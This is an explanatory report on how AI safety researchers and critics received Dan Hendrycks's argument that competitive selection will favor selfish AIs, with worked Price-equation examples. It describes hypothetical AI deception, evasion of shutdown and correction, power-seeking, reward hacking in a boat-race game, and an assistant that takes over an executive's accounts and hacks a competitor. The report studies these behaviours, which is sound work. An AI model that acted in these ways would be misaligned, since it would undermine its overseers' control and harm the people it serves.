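# How AI safety researchers received the argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans

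## The argument and the older case it was measured against

In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, published a paper arguing that competition among companies and among states will favor AI systems that spread at human expense, and that people could lose control of their future as a result. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he founded with Oliver Zhang in 2022. He was previously known for technical work, including MMLU, a widely used test of language models. He says he wrote the paper for a wide audience, and he makes much of the argument through stories and examples from animal behavior. People who had worked on AI risk for years already had reasons to expect disaster that do not depend on evolution, and those reasons are the obvious comparison for his argument.

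The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* briefly summarizes the argument's two premises. The first is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition can weaken safety measures and determine which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Cooperation does evolve, in ants for instance, but Hendrycks argues that AI development lacks the conditions that produce it. He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish.

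Hendrycks varies in how confidently he concludes that AIs will be selfish. In undated lecture slides that share the paper's title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he states flatly that advanced AIs "will be selfish", although a premise on the same slide says only that natural selection "may" dominate. In the paper, he writes that evolutionary forces could give the most influential agents selfish tendencies, and in its conclusion that AIs "will likely be selfish". Critics who attack the flat prediction can therefore easily end up arguing about a different claim from defenders who hold only that selfish AIs are possible.

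### Selection without biology

Hendrycks uses natural selection in a generalized sense, to mean change in a population that happens because some variants spread or stay in use more than others, whether or not the variants are alive. An AI system's fitness is how widely people or other AIs copy it, imitate it or keep using it compared with its rivals. His main example is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer every advantage it could, but the browser fell behind and users left. Microsoft then built the browser's successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's fitness therefore includes Microsoft's imitation of it as well as its own users.

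The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection takes place, and these Lewontin conditions hold up the first half of the argument. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, repeat the case that AIs satisfy all of them:

- Variation: individuals differ. Many developers build many AI systems with different features and abilities.
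- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers base the next generation of models on their most successful current ones, and rival companies imitate them.
- Different rates of propagation: some variants spread more than others. An AI may spread further because it acts autonomously, automates labor or makes its own deactivation less likely.

Hendrycks counts it as retention when developers train a model from scratch but reuse architectures and datasets that worked before, so the requirement can be met without anything like reproduction.

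For the claim that none of this depends on genes, Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Let z be the amount of some trait in a system and w that system's fitness, and let a bar stand for the average over the population. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The covariance term measures whether systems with more of the trait also spread more. The remaining term measures how far copies differ from their originals. Suppose half of the AI agents in use are hard to switch off, and companies replace each of these with three copies and each of the others with one. The share that is hard to switch off rises from 50 percent to 75 percent, even if nobody wanted that. If developers then rework one in three of the hard-to-switch-off copies so that people can switch them off easily, the share returns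 to 50 percent, even though selection was just as strong. So if AIs meet the Lewontin conditions, some selection follows, but which traits benefit and whether deliberate redesign cancels the gain remain open questions.

Hendrycks regards the generality of the conditions as an advantage over earlier arguments. In the slides he calls his argument "a question of degree" because selection on AIs is certain to occur and only its intensity is in doubt. Intensity depends on the amount of competition, how much the systems vary and how fast they adapt, and he expects all of these to be high. However, the fact that something evolves by selection does not make it dangerous. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and he does not claim that they all threaten anyone. Car designs are not agents, and political parties cannot exist without people. The danger has to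 come from which traits are selected, so the argument also needs its premise about selfishness.

### Selfish behavior and how it spreads

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it tends to increase its own propagation, often at the expense of others. It does not need selfish intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish, and so is the liver fluke that drives an infected ant up a blade of grass to where a grazing animal will eat it. He also counts an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless, even if the AI doesn't know what a person is. He takes what he calls an information-centered view, in which a system can propagate itself by helping others that carry similar information. An AI that is generous to other AIs and indifferent to humans is therefore selfish by his definition.

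This is a very broad use of "selfish." Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to AI managers that lay off thousands of workers in the name of efficiency, and to AIs so charming that their users would protest at losing them. A reader who grants that AIs will be selfish in this sense has granted that some products will spread in ways that are bad for some people, which is a much weaker claim than that AIs will work against humanity. Hendrycks needs the stronger outcome for his catastrophic conclusion, and he reaches it by arguing that even indifferent AIs will do great harm once they are smarter than people and people depend on them.

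The paper's central story is about companies that loosen the rules they give their AI agents. Each company would prefer a careful agent, but an agent with fewer restrictions has more options, so the careful company falls behind and loosens its rules too. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this by comparing an AI under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and more. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay for TIME magazine, Hendrycks (2023) describes a chief executive who asks an AI assistant to draft emails and suggest purchases. The assistant does well, so it gets full control of the inbox and then access to the bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less and gives it more open-ended assignments, eventually including exploiting security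 flaws in a competitor's computer systems. Firms that restrict their AIs more tightly are meanwhile falling behind, and the executive ends up with the title but little control.

In both stories, people lose control through a series of decisions that are each sensible on their own, without anyone building an AI that wants power. The stories assume that looser rules bring in extra profit that outweighs any resulting lawsuits, accidents and lost customers. Hendrycks supports this assumption by claiming that competition has already been eroding safety over the history of AI.

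He expects some good traits to spread, such as accuracy and efficiency. The ones that worry him are these:

- deception, including merely appearing useful and telling users what they want to hear;
- self-preservation, which can be as undramatic as being awkward to remove from a company's daily operations;
- power-seeking, since an agent with more influence and resources serves its owner better and so gets adopted more;
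- whatever makes people dependent on the system or attached to it;
- opacity, where a system that performs better is also harder to inspect.

Several of these traits would be desirable in a product, up to a point. A company wants software that its customers rely on, and an agent that can gather resources for a task is more useful than one that cannot. This is part of what makes the argument plausible, since people could select for such traits without being malicious or stupid. It also makes it hard to say when an ordinary commercial trait becomes dangerous.

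Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy for these traits. The first, which he calls objectives, consists of the incentives developers use in training. One of his suggestions is a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates represent rival moral theories in proportion to how likely each theory is to be right. The second, internal safety, covers methods for looking inside a system or constraining it from within, such as tools for inspecting neural networks and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that screens an agent's possible actions and removes the harmful ones. The third, institutions, includes regulation, agreements between states, and a Leviathan, his name (borrowed from Hobbes) for a coalition of cooperating AIs and humans strong enough to restrain any AI that tries to dominate.

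He thinks that each of these has flaws and that the best hope is to combine them. AI safety researchers would already have known much of the material on objectives and internal safety. The institutional part follows more directly from his diagnosis. If competition selects for the bad traits, a developer who perfects its own agent has improved only one competitor, and others may still build a less scrupulous agent that outsells it. He therefore closes by urging corporations and states to cooperate closely enough to eliminate the competitive pressure. He also recommends more safety research and advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades.

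### Two restatements

Hendrycks brought the argument to a much larger public with the TIME essay of 31 May 2023. It opens by referring to a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which his Center had published earlier that month and which was signed by hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies. Hendrycks gives the three Lewontin conditions, the example of social media algorithms that survive by being addictive, and three reasons to worry: selection makes AIs hard to control, evolution tends to produce selfish behavior, and people will select against AIs that are easy to turn off. The last reason is his answer to the common question of why we could not simply pull the plug.

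The TIME essay summarizes the worry well but leaves out much of the support for it. In a section of the paper, Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate and argues that each would fail to protect humans from AIs. The essay omits all of this and reduces the remedies to early regulation and public funding for safety research. Readers who first saw the argument in TIME could reasonably have thought that Hendrycks had forgotten about cooperation in nature.

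The other restatement is section 3.3 of the *Overview*, from June 2023, which draws heavily on the paper, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. It mainly adds a place for the argument in a classification of catastrophic AI risks. They divide these risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They put evolutionary pressures under AI race, with arms races and corporate competition, and describe the causes in that category as environmental or structural. They describe the causes of rogue AIs as internal, and include in that category systems that exploit flawed objectives, systems whose goals drift, and systems that seek power because it helps them.

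By mid-2023, Hendrycks and his coauthors were treating selection and the difficulty of controlling a smart agent as different sources of risk. They also ranked them, at least loosely, calling a failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The two sources overlap in their effects, though, since deception and resistance to human control appear under both.

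### The case that longtime safety writers already held

In this report, "longtime" writers are those who were publishing on the loss of human control over AI before the field changed so much in 2023. When the Center for AI Safety announced the paper, it remarked that researchers and domain experts had done most of the talking about AI safety for several years, and that this had changed within a few months. The longtime writers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. They disagree about a great deal, including how likely catastrophe is. Hendrycks knows this group's work and names *Superintelligence* among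 the things that led him to AI safety.

These writers were mostly concerned with misaligned optimization, in which a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A single system could do this, with or without competitors. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a measurable substitute, and the system gets good at that. Hendrycks himself retells the case of an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle through the same three targets forever, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. The worry is about a system with the same kind of fault and enough intelligence to achieve its goals in the world. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason not to rely on intelligence to correct the fault. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could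 in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a system could be brilliant at planning and have no final goal except calculating the decimal places of pi. Bostrom adds that simple goals like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as survival and resources. It explains why a wrong goal would be dangerous even if the goal has nothing to do with people. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Bostrom makes the same argument for keeping one's goals unchanged, because an agent will no longer work for its old goals once someone has rewritten them. He credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro,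 who wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who drafted a paper on the thesis during a fellowship at Hendrycks's Center, lists self-preservation, desire preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition as the standard examples. He treats the thesis as something to test with decision theory, so not everyone near the field took it as settled.

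Bostrom's 2012 paper uses evolution to contrast AIs with space aliens. An alien would be a product of evolution, so it would be unsurprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. For Bostrom, AIs' lack of an evolutionary past is a reason to expect their final goals to be stranger than an alien's. Hendrycks in effect treats AIs as products of evolution, with companies and armies as the environment. The two arrive at overlapping lists of dangerous behavior from opposite starting points. Bostrom's agent avoids shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would defeat its goal. In Hendrycks's population, most of the agents that people can easily shut down have been shut down, and those that remain need not have reasoned about shutdown.

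Hendrycks himself compares his argument with the older case. In an appendix to the paper, he complains that earlier work has struggled to give robust reasons why AI agents would turn against humans. He says it relies on flaws in training or random failures, while his own argument relies on a process he considers bound to operate. He also doubts the standard example of an AI obsessed with making paperclips, which he thinks would do badly in a world full of AIs without that obsession. A table in the Hendrycks slides compares the two views. In the older view, a single fanatical optimizer suddenly wipes us out and any misalignment means doom, while in the evolutionary view, many agents gradually erode our position and some misalignment is inevitable.

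The column on the older case is Hendrycks's own summary, and it is less careful than Bostrom's account. In the summary, an instrumental incentive "will go to infinity". Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means and that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, they would care about survival "to some degree". He also considers interactions between agents, including cases where they change their own goals so that others will trust them in a deal. Hendrycks's complaint about fragile mechanisms is harder to dismiss, because it is fair to ask how often training would go wrong in the required way. But his own argument raises a similar question, since it depends on selection being strong enough to overcome what developers are trying to do, and the Lewontin conditions do not establish that.

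### Three possible verdicts

A longtime safety writer could take any of three positions on the evolutionary argument. One is that it describes a danger separate from misaligned optimization. That would be right only if competition could push humans aside even when every developer got exactly the AI it intended. Solving misaligned optimization would then not remove the danger, and the institutional remedies would matter most.

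The argument might instead restate instrumental convergence. Bostrom's reasoning would already lead one to expect a capable agent to preserve itself, deceive and pursue power, and in the slides Hendrycks describes all three as "instrumentally useful for information propagation". On this reading, the Darwinian vocabulary may help explain the danger to newcomers, but it gives researchers nothing new to prevent.

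The harshest criticism is that the argument is a weaker substitute for the older one about misaligned optimization. It requires many competing AIs, enough generations for selection to work, and nobody able to stop the competition, whereas the older argument requires one capable system with the wrong goal. If this criticism is right, using the argument for advocacy could also do some harm, because readers who find its flaw may conclude that the whole case for worrying about AI fails too.

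## The first responses in 2023

Few of the people best qualified to judge the paper commented publicly on it when it came out. Hendrycks posted it to two forums where AI safety researchers discuss new work, and it drew three comments there. The most prominent critic, Tyler Cowen, is an economist who does not work on AI safety.

### The forum postings

Hendrycks released the paper on 28 March 2023 and kept revising it until 18 July. On 30 March, under the username Dan H, he posted its executive summary to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, where many users worry about AI. That post, *AI and Evolution* (2023), has a score of 41 and one comment, which a user called EJT wrote within seven hours. Hendrycks also posted the summary to the Alignment Forum, a more technical site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, where it has a score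 of 11 and two comments.

Hendrycks added a note for the Alignment Forum's readers, in which he described the paper as being about a concern that arises when there are many agents. He recommended two parts of it, the proposal for a Leviathan and the argument that existing moral systems may not be compatible with humans. The example given in the second is impartial consequentialism, the view that one should do whatever has the best results, counting everyone's interests equally. An AI that held this view might see no reason to favor humans over a much larger number of AIs. Hendrycks seems to have expected these readers to be familiar with deception and power-seeking, and to find the material on many agents newer.

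The scores are weak evidence of what safety researchers thought. Each is the total of votes for and against, with established users' votes counting for more, so a score of 41 could come from a couple of dozen readers or fewer. People also vote for a post because they are glad someone raised the subject. Both posts contained only the summary and a link, so people could vote without opening the paper.

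The comments are more informative, though few. The two substantive ones both question Hendrycks's treatment of altruism, and neither disputes that selection will act on AIs. This is consistent with the second premise being the weaker one, but both commenters chose to write about altruism, so their comments don't show whether other readers accepted the first premise.

### Cowen's demand for a model

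Cowen, who teaches economics at George Mason University, responded to the paper on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes. His post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, was online by 4 April. He calls Hendrycks a serious person, well known in his area, but does not understand why Hendrycks sees so much force in his own paper. His main complaint is that the paper is a string of verbal arguments, though he admits that he has written plenty of those himself. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he asks why nobody has applied them to AIs before drawing such extreme conclusions.

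Cowen's first point is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and the image generator Midjourney 5 was popular because it pleased people too. If AIs will evolve to please us for a while, a modeler has to ask how much ruthlessness people want in the agents that work for them. Cowen says he does not look for ruthless employees or research assistants, but he allows that the answer depends on context and wonders whether "the finance bots" are supposed to end the world. He thinks the result might be a fairly cooperative, decentralized system, and that anyone who doubts this should treat it as the main question.

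Hendrycks would agree with his critics that people do much of the selecting. In his TIME essay, a chief executive gives an AI assistant more control because it has performed so well. He and his critics disagree about what people can see when they choose. In his summary, Dan H argues that people will be able to judge AIs only by whether the AIs achieve their goals, so people will copy the most effective ones, including any that use harmful or illegal methods without getting caught.

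Whether owners prefer ruthless agents depends on how often those agents get caught and how much that costs the owner. Suppose a ruthless agent earns its owner $10,000 a month more than a careful one, and getting caught costs the owner $100,000. If the chance of getting caught is 5 percent a month, the expected cost is $5,000 and the ruthless agent is more profitable. At 20 percent, the expected cost is $20,000 and owners will prefer the careful agent. The two are equally profitable at 10 percent. Cowen's optimism therefore requires that people notice most of the harm and that the owner pays for it, while Hendrycks's pessimism requires that agents hide the harm well or that victims cannot make the owner pay. Neither of them estimates these quantities, and Cowen is right that a model would at least have made it necessary to address them.

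Cowen's second idea is that people can apply principal-agent contracts to AIs. In economics, a principal hires an agent without being able to observe everything the agent does, but can influence it by tying its pay to results. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff, the textbook solution is to charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever the project earns. The agent then bears the full loss from its own slacking, and the principal does as well as if it could observe everything. Economists call this a first-best result, and Cowen thinks people might get one from AIs. A risk-averse agent wants some protection against bad luck, and that protection weakens its incentive to work. It will therefore shirk somewhat, though Cowen expects it still to do a fair amount of work under many conditions. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in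 them, and selection would act on them again.

This idea weakens Hendrycks's argument less. A contract works only if the agent values the payment and cannot simply take it, and if somebody can enforce the terms. Cowen partly concedes this when he says that contracts will work "for some while into the evolutionary process". Contracts also address a different problem from the one that worries Hendrycks. The usual fear is that an agent will do too little for its principal, but the AI in Hendrycks's example works so hard for the executive's company that it exploits security flaws in a competitor's systems. A contract that gave this AI all the profits would make things worse unless the AI also had to pay for the damage. Even a perfect contract between owner and AI would not protect the competitor.

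Both of Cowen's ideas apply mainly to an early period, and he says the long-run effect of selecting for pleasing AIs is unclear. Hendrycks worries most about a later stage, when people depend on AIs and can no longer easily replace them. A model based only on Cowen's two ideas would be least useful for studying that later stage, where he and Hendrycks disagree most. It could still show whether the early period tends to produce AIs that would be safe to depend on.

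Cowen also objects to the evidence. He says the paper's discussion of decentralized incentives relies mostly on two odd examples. One is a dog that pushed children into the Seine to rescue them, and Cowen asks how often that happens. The other is the story that a bounty on cobras in India led people to breed them, which he thinks is probably false. The objection is fair, because such stories can illustrate how rewarding a measured result may backfire, but not how often it does or how quickly the person offering the reward notices. Cowen's page numbers come from an early version of the paper and may not match the July revision.

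Cowen's sharpest questions are about the probability of doom, which he says Hendrycks puts above 80 percent. He asks how robust and well validated a model should be before the director of the Center for AI Safety announces such a figure, and which professional standards of risk communication Hendrycks is following. He ends by offering to talk Hendrycks down to 79 percent. Cowen does not quote Hendrycks's estimate or say where he gave it.

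The question deserved an answer, but Hendrycks is not known to have replied. A verbal argument about selection pressures cannot establish whether the risk is 20 percent or 80. The forum summary also sounds much more hopeful than the 80 percent figure. According to the summary, with care and prudence people can ensure that AI is beneficial, which fits with the figure only if Hendrycks expected people to be careless. But Cowen goes too far in treating the number as a conclusion of this one paper, because Hendrycks's estimate may also have covered the risks he distinguishes from competition, such as malicious use.

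### Whether a formal model would help

About a week later, Cowen extended the complaint to the whole field. In a second post in Marginal Revolution (2023), he asked GPT-4 for the leading attempt to publish a canonical, refereed paper on the risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He wanted a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 found no such paper and instead listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not a refereed article. Cowen had also asked several people who ought to know, and none could name one. He argued that if the risk is 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He added that the absence of a paper did not make the claims wrong.

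Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then on OpenAI's governance team, replied to this second post in the comments, and Cowen republished the reply as a separate post. Ngo did not mention Hendrycks's paper. He agreed that alignment researchers had generally not tried hard enough to clarify their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. His own paper was under review at a leading machine learning conference, but Cowen had already looked at it and dismissed it as nowhere near what he wanted.

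However, Ngo did not think a formal model would clarify much. He had written his paper to establish misaligned power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a key priority, whether they put the probability at 10 or 90 percent.

For the risk Ngo was writing about, a formal model would probably disappoint Cowen, as an existing attempt suggests.

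The writer Rohit Krishnan published a formula for "scary AI" in December 2022, and New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blog post responding to Cowen, reproduces it. Krishnan modeled it on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors. His version multiplies nine factors, which he assumes are independent. Giving each factor a probability of 80 percent yields 13 percent overall, and giving each 90 percent yields 39 percent. An overall probability above 80 percent requires factors that average about 98 percent. The result depends heavily on how many factors the modeler lists and on the assumption that they are independent. The hard question about misaligned optimization is what goals training produces in a neural network, and a modeler would have to assume the answer.

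Cowen has the better case on Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks makes a claim about which traits spread through a population when several pressures push in different directions. Biologists and economists build models for this kind of problem, and the Price equation, which Hendrycks uses, is a starting point. A model could not supply the true strength of each pressure, but it could show how strong competition must be to outweigh customers' preferences and developers' corrections. Ngo's point about 10 and 90 percent doesn't help here either. Either figure would justify more research, but Hendrycks also wants companies and states to eliminate competitive pressure. That would require large sacrifices, and whether they are justified depends a good deal on the size of the risk.

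New Savanna is much more dismissive than Cowen. Its author compares worry about AI doom to millennial movements, which have often predicted the end of the world, and argues that if the people making these claims are millennialists, we can safely disregard them. This argument addresses neither of Hendrycks's premises, and people who behave like a sect can still be right about a danger. The author also complains that arguments on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the Alignment Forum, rarely leave it, and that its users neglect relevant academic work. Ngo had conceded part of this criticism.

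### What longtime safety writers said

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly surveys of AI news and is very worried about extinction, found the paper through Cowen's post. In early April he wrote that he was setting it aside "sight unseen" to cover it fully later. No such coverage is known from the following months. His survey for the week of Hendrycks's TIME essay mentions another TIME article on the dangers of AI, by the researcher Katja Grace, but leaves out Hendrycks's, possibly because it appeared too late in the week.

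That survey does discuss a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Hanson thinks that natural selection will change our descendants beyond recognition whether or not we build AGI, so we have no good reason to favor humans over the AIs that might replace them. Mowshowitz calls this "remarkably anti-persuasive" and expects people who understand the argument to support the policies Hanson opposes. Hanson and Hendrycks both expect selection to continue in a future with AIs, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Neither Hanson's argument nor Mowshowitz's answer is a comment on Hendrycks's paper.

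Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano are not known to have commented explicitly on the paper or the TIME essay. Neither are Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes. They may have commented in places that are hard to search, such as social media or private correspondence.

Their silence is compatible with any of the three verdicts. Someone who thought the paper restated instrumental convergence might have seen no need to reply, and so might someone who found it weak. They were also busy. The paper came out in the same week as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky published an article in TIME at about the same time. Mowshowitz devoted a section of his early April survey to responses to the letter, and answered Yudkowsky's article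 in a separate post. He gave no verdict on the paper because he had not read it, and he is the only longtime writer whose reason for not giving one is known.

One safety organization did discuss the argument at length. In June the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, released a podcast episode of more than two hours, *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It covers the corporate race, deceptive AI, how competition erodes safety, and different paradigms of AI risk. People at the institute evidently thought the argument worth the time, but the invitation doesn't mean they endorsed it.

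An apparently anonymous LessWrong user, criticizing Forrest Landry's argument that long-term AGI safety is impossible, noted that part of it resembles Hendrycks's argument. The user pointed out that Hendrycks himself lists ways to counter evolutionary pressure. If people can change the incentives so that benign AIs have higher fitness, the user argued, nobody can be 99 percent confident of a bad outcome. This objection applies more to Landry, who is nearly certain, than to Hendrycks, who claims only that selfish AIs are likely. The user also warned that respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong, and gave Malthus as an example.

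The philosophers Boudry and Friederich later published a full-length reply, *The Selfish Machine?*. They examine whether selection would give AIs the drives for self-preservation and dominance typical of evolved creatures, and do not find Hendrycks's argument compelling as it stands. The editor of the special issue that included their paper announced it on LessWrong in a post with the same title as Cowen's, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. The editor calls the evolutionary idea influential and describes it as a reason to think that value alignment is "bound to fail". Hendrycks had made a milder claim on the forums, that people could still avoid the outcome if they reduced the competition.

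## Whether AI development is natural selection at all

Hendrycks's premise that natural selection may dominate AI development combines two claims. The modest one is that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions of variation, retention and different rates of propagation. This is hard to deny, since languages and legal systems meet the same conditions. The more ambitious claim is that the resulting selection is strong enough, and builds up over enough generations, to determine what AIs are like. Boudry and Friederich accept the modest claim but doubt the ambitious one.

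In an appendix, Hendrycks writes that the Lewontin conditions establish that natural selection "would be present and distort the AI population", almost treating selection's presence and its distorting effect as the same thing. But whether it distorts the population depends on the sizes of the two terms in the Price equation, which can cancel each other out.

### How a favored trait can fail to spread

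Of the two terms, Cov(w, z) / w̄ measures selection and E(w Δz) / w̄ measures how far copies differ from their originals. An invented example, which does not come from Hendrycks or his critics, shows how they can balance over many generations. In it, 10 of 100 AI systems are evasive, meaning that they are good at avoiding shutdown and correction. The trait z is 1 for an evasive system and 0 for any other, so its average z̄ is the evasive share, 0.10. Fitness w is the number of copies that users make of a system, which averages 1.2 for evasive systems and 1 for the rest. The 100 systems leave 12 + 90 = 102 copies, so average fitness w̄ is 1.02.

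The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of the two averages: 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.10 = 0.018. Dividing by 1.02 gives slightly less than 0.018, so the evasive share rises from 10 percent to about 11.8 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since 12 of the 102 copies are evasive. The increase compounds, so if nothing else happened, evasive systems would make up about half the population after 12 generations.

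If developers find and fix 15 percent of the evasive copies in each generation, Δz averages −0.15 for evasive systems and 0 for the rest, and E(w Δz) is 0.10 × 1.2 × (−0.15) = −0.018. This exactly cancels the covariance, so the evasive share stays at 10 percent. Developers fix 1.8 of the 12 evasive copies, leaving 10.2 evasive systems out of 102. All three Lewontin conditions still hold: the systems differ, 85 percent of evasive copies remain evasive, and evasive systems spread faster.

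The outcome depends heavily on how much developers correct. If they fix 5 percent of evasive copies, the evasive share climbs to 70 percent and settles there. If they fix 10 percent, it settles at 40 percent, and if they fix more than about 17 percent, the trait gradually dies out. Selection favors evasive systems equally strongly in all of these cases, so we can't predict much about how many there will be from that fact alone.

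In the same appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that the trait itself help cause the higher rate of propagation, and that later generations retain the variation "without developmental bias". A developmental bias is a tendency for copies to depart from their originals in a particular direction, and developers who keep fixing evasive copies introduce one. The example therefore meets the conditions in the main text but not those in the appendix. Whether real AI development meets the stricter conditions depends on how much developers correct their AIs.

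Hendrycks also says that anyone who dismisses natural selection as negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. The example adds a third possibility, that selection is strong but correction is equally strong. Hendrycks would answer that competition also weakens correction. That may be true, but it is a claim about companies and governments, and the Lewontin conditions are not evidence for it.

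### Yudkowsky's earlier objection

Yudkowsky complained about loose uses of evolution more than fifteen years before Hendrycks's paper. His *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) begins by quoting Perry Metzger, who expected natural selection to continue indefinitely. Metzger compared getting rid of it to getting rid of gravitation, arguing that there will be selection pressure as long as resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replies by asking how much selection pressure there will be.

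He uses the covariance term as the simplest form of Price's equation and mentions only in passing that it needs a correction term. He is mainly interested in what selection needs to produce a complex adaptation, such as an eye, where many parts have to work together. A gene that gives its bearers a 3 percent advantage may take 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it start to spread. This works in biology because DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so the earlier gene is still there when the later one arrives.

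Yudkowsky argues that corporations don't evolve in this sense, even though they compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies. Much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers, and chief executives "cannot divide themselves by fission". If corporations hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations back, the effects of any earlier selection have been lost. Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms, but he compares this to the way we see fewer of the stars that explode soon after forming. The surviving stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones. People design the complex features of a corporation, and whether it went bankrupt adds only a little information about which designs work.

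His other example, molecular machines that copy themselves, has the reverse problem. The machines could have perfect inheritance over thousands of generations, but engineers could also prevent nearly all variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had proposed encrypting the machines' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble everything. Almost any error would then be fatal, and the working machines would all be identical. With hardly any variation, the covariance is close to zero however fast the machines multiply.

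Yudkowsky's concluding list of conditions is much more demanding than Lewontin's. It requires things that replicate, substantial variation in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, and a lasting correlation between the two. The characteristics must also be inherited accurately over many generations, with frequent births of a large part of the population, and all these conditions must hold through many rounds.

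Hendrycks seems to contradict this when he says that retention does not require copying. On his account, AIs meet the condition as long as earlier generations influence later ones "in any way". He points out that chemistry descends from alchemy even though ideas have no chromosomes. He is right about the equation, which does not specify how generations come to resemble each other. But Yudkowsky is asking how far selection can go, and that depends heavily on how close the resemblance is.

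Another invented calculation shows why. Suppose selection pushes an average trait up by one unit per generation, and each new generation keeps a fraction h of everything gained so far. The total gain can never exceed h / (1 − h) units. If h is 0.5, the limit is one unit, and the population soon stops changing even though selection continues. If h is 0.9, the limit is nine units, and if h is 0.99, it is 99. Any similarity between generations allows selection to have some effect, but complicated traits can develop only if the similarity is close and lasting.

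AI development currently resembles both of Yudkowsky's examples. Copies of a finished model are exact, like the encrypted machines, so selection can act on little except how people customize and instruct them. Successive models differ a great deal, but developers often train them from scratch and keep only some of their predecessors' architecture, data and methods. There have also been few generations by evolutionary standards.

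Hendrycks expects many more generations once AIs develop other AIs. He thinks they could modify their designs hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and a human lifetime could contain millions or billions of generations. That would be enough to meet even Yudkowsky's standard. But this would happen only after people had handed AI development over to AIs, so it cannot explain why people would lose control in the first place.

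An objection from a reader of Yudkowsky's essay supports Hendrycks more. The reader imagined self-replicating machines with a separate circuit that stops them from multiplying. If a mutation disables the circuit in one machine, that machine's descendants multiply without limit. This takes a single step of selection and no complex adaptation, because the mutation only has to break the circuit.

Some of the changes that worry Hendrycks are small edits, such as replacing the rule "never break the law" with a weaker one, and companies could spread them by copying whichever agent earns the most. Skill at deceiving people is much more complicated, and Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests that a few generations of market competition could not produce it. It would have to come from the designers or from training, and selection could then make it more common. Hendrycks can therefore still claim that selection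 chooses among the traits AIs already have, but the claim that it creates those traits would need the long and accurate inheritance that Yudkowsky describes.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich credit Hendrycks with using a rigorous definition, since earlier writers had often assumed that evolution is a march toward higher intelligence with machines as the next stage. But they think the definition is too permissive for his purpose. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which compares how fully populations undergo Darwinian evolution along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals replicate, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

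Organisms with accurate but imperfect inheritance and plenty of variation are standard cases of natural selection. Empires are marginal cases because successful ones grow at the expense of others but do not have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they replicate very well but hardly ever mutate.

Boudry and Friederich give several reasons to think that AIs are also a marginal case. It is unclear whether variation among them will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Developers borrow innovations from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. Designers may also build new systems from scratch instead of making small modifications to old ones.

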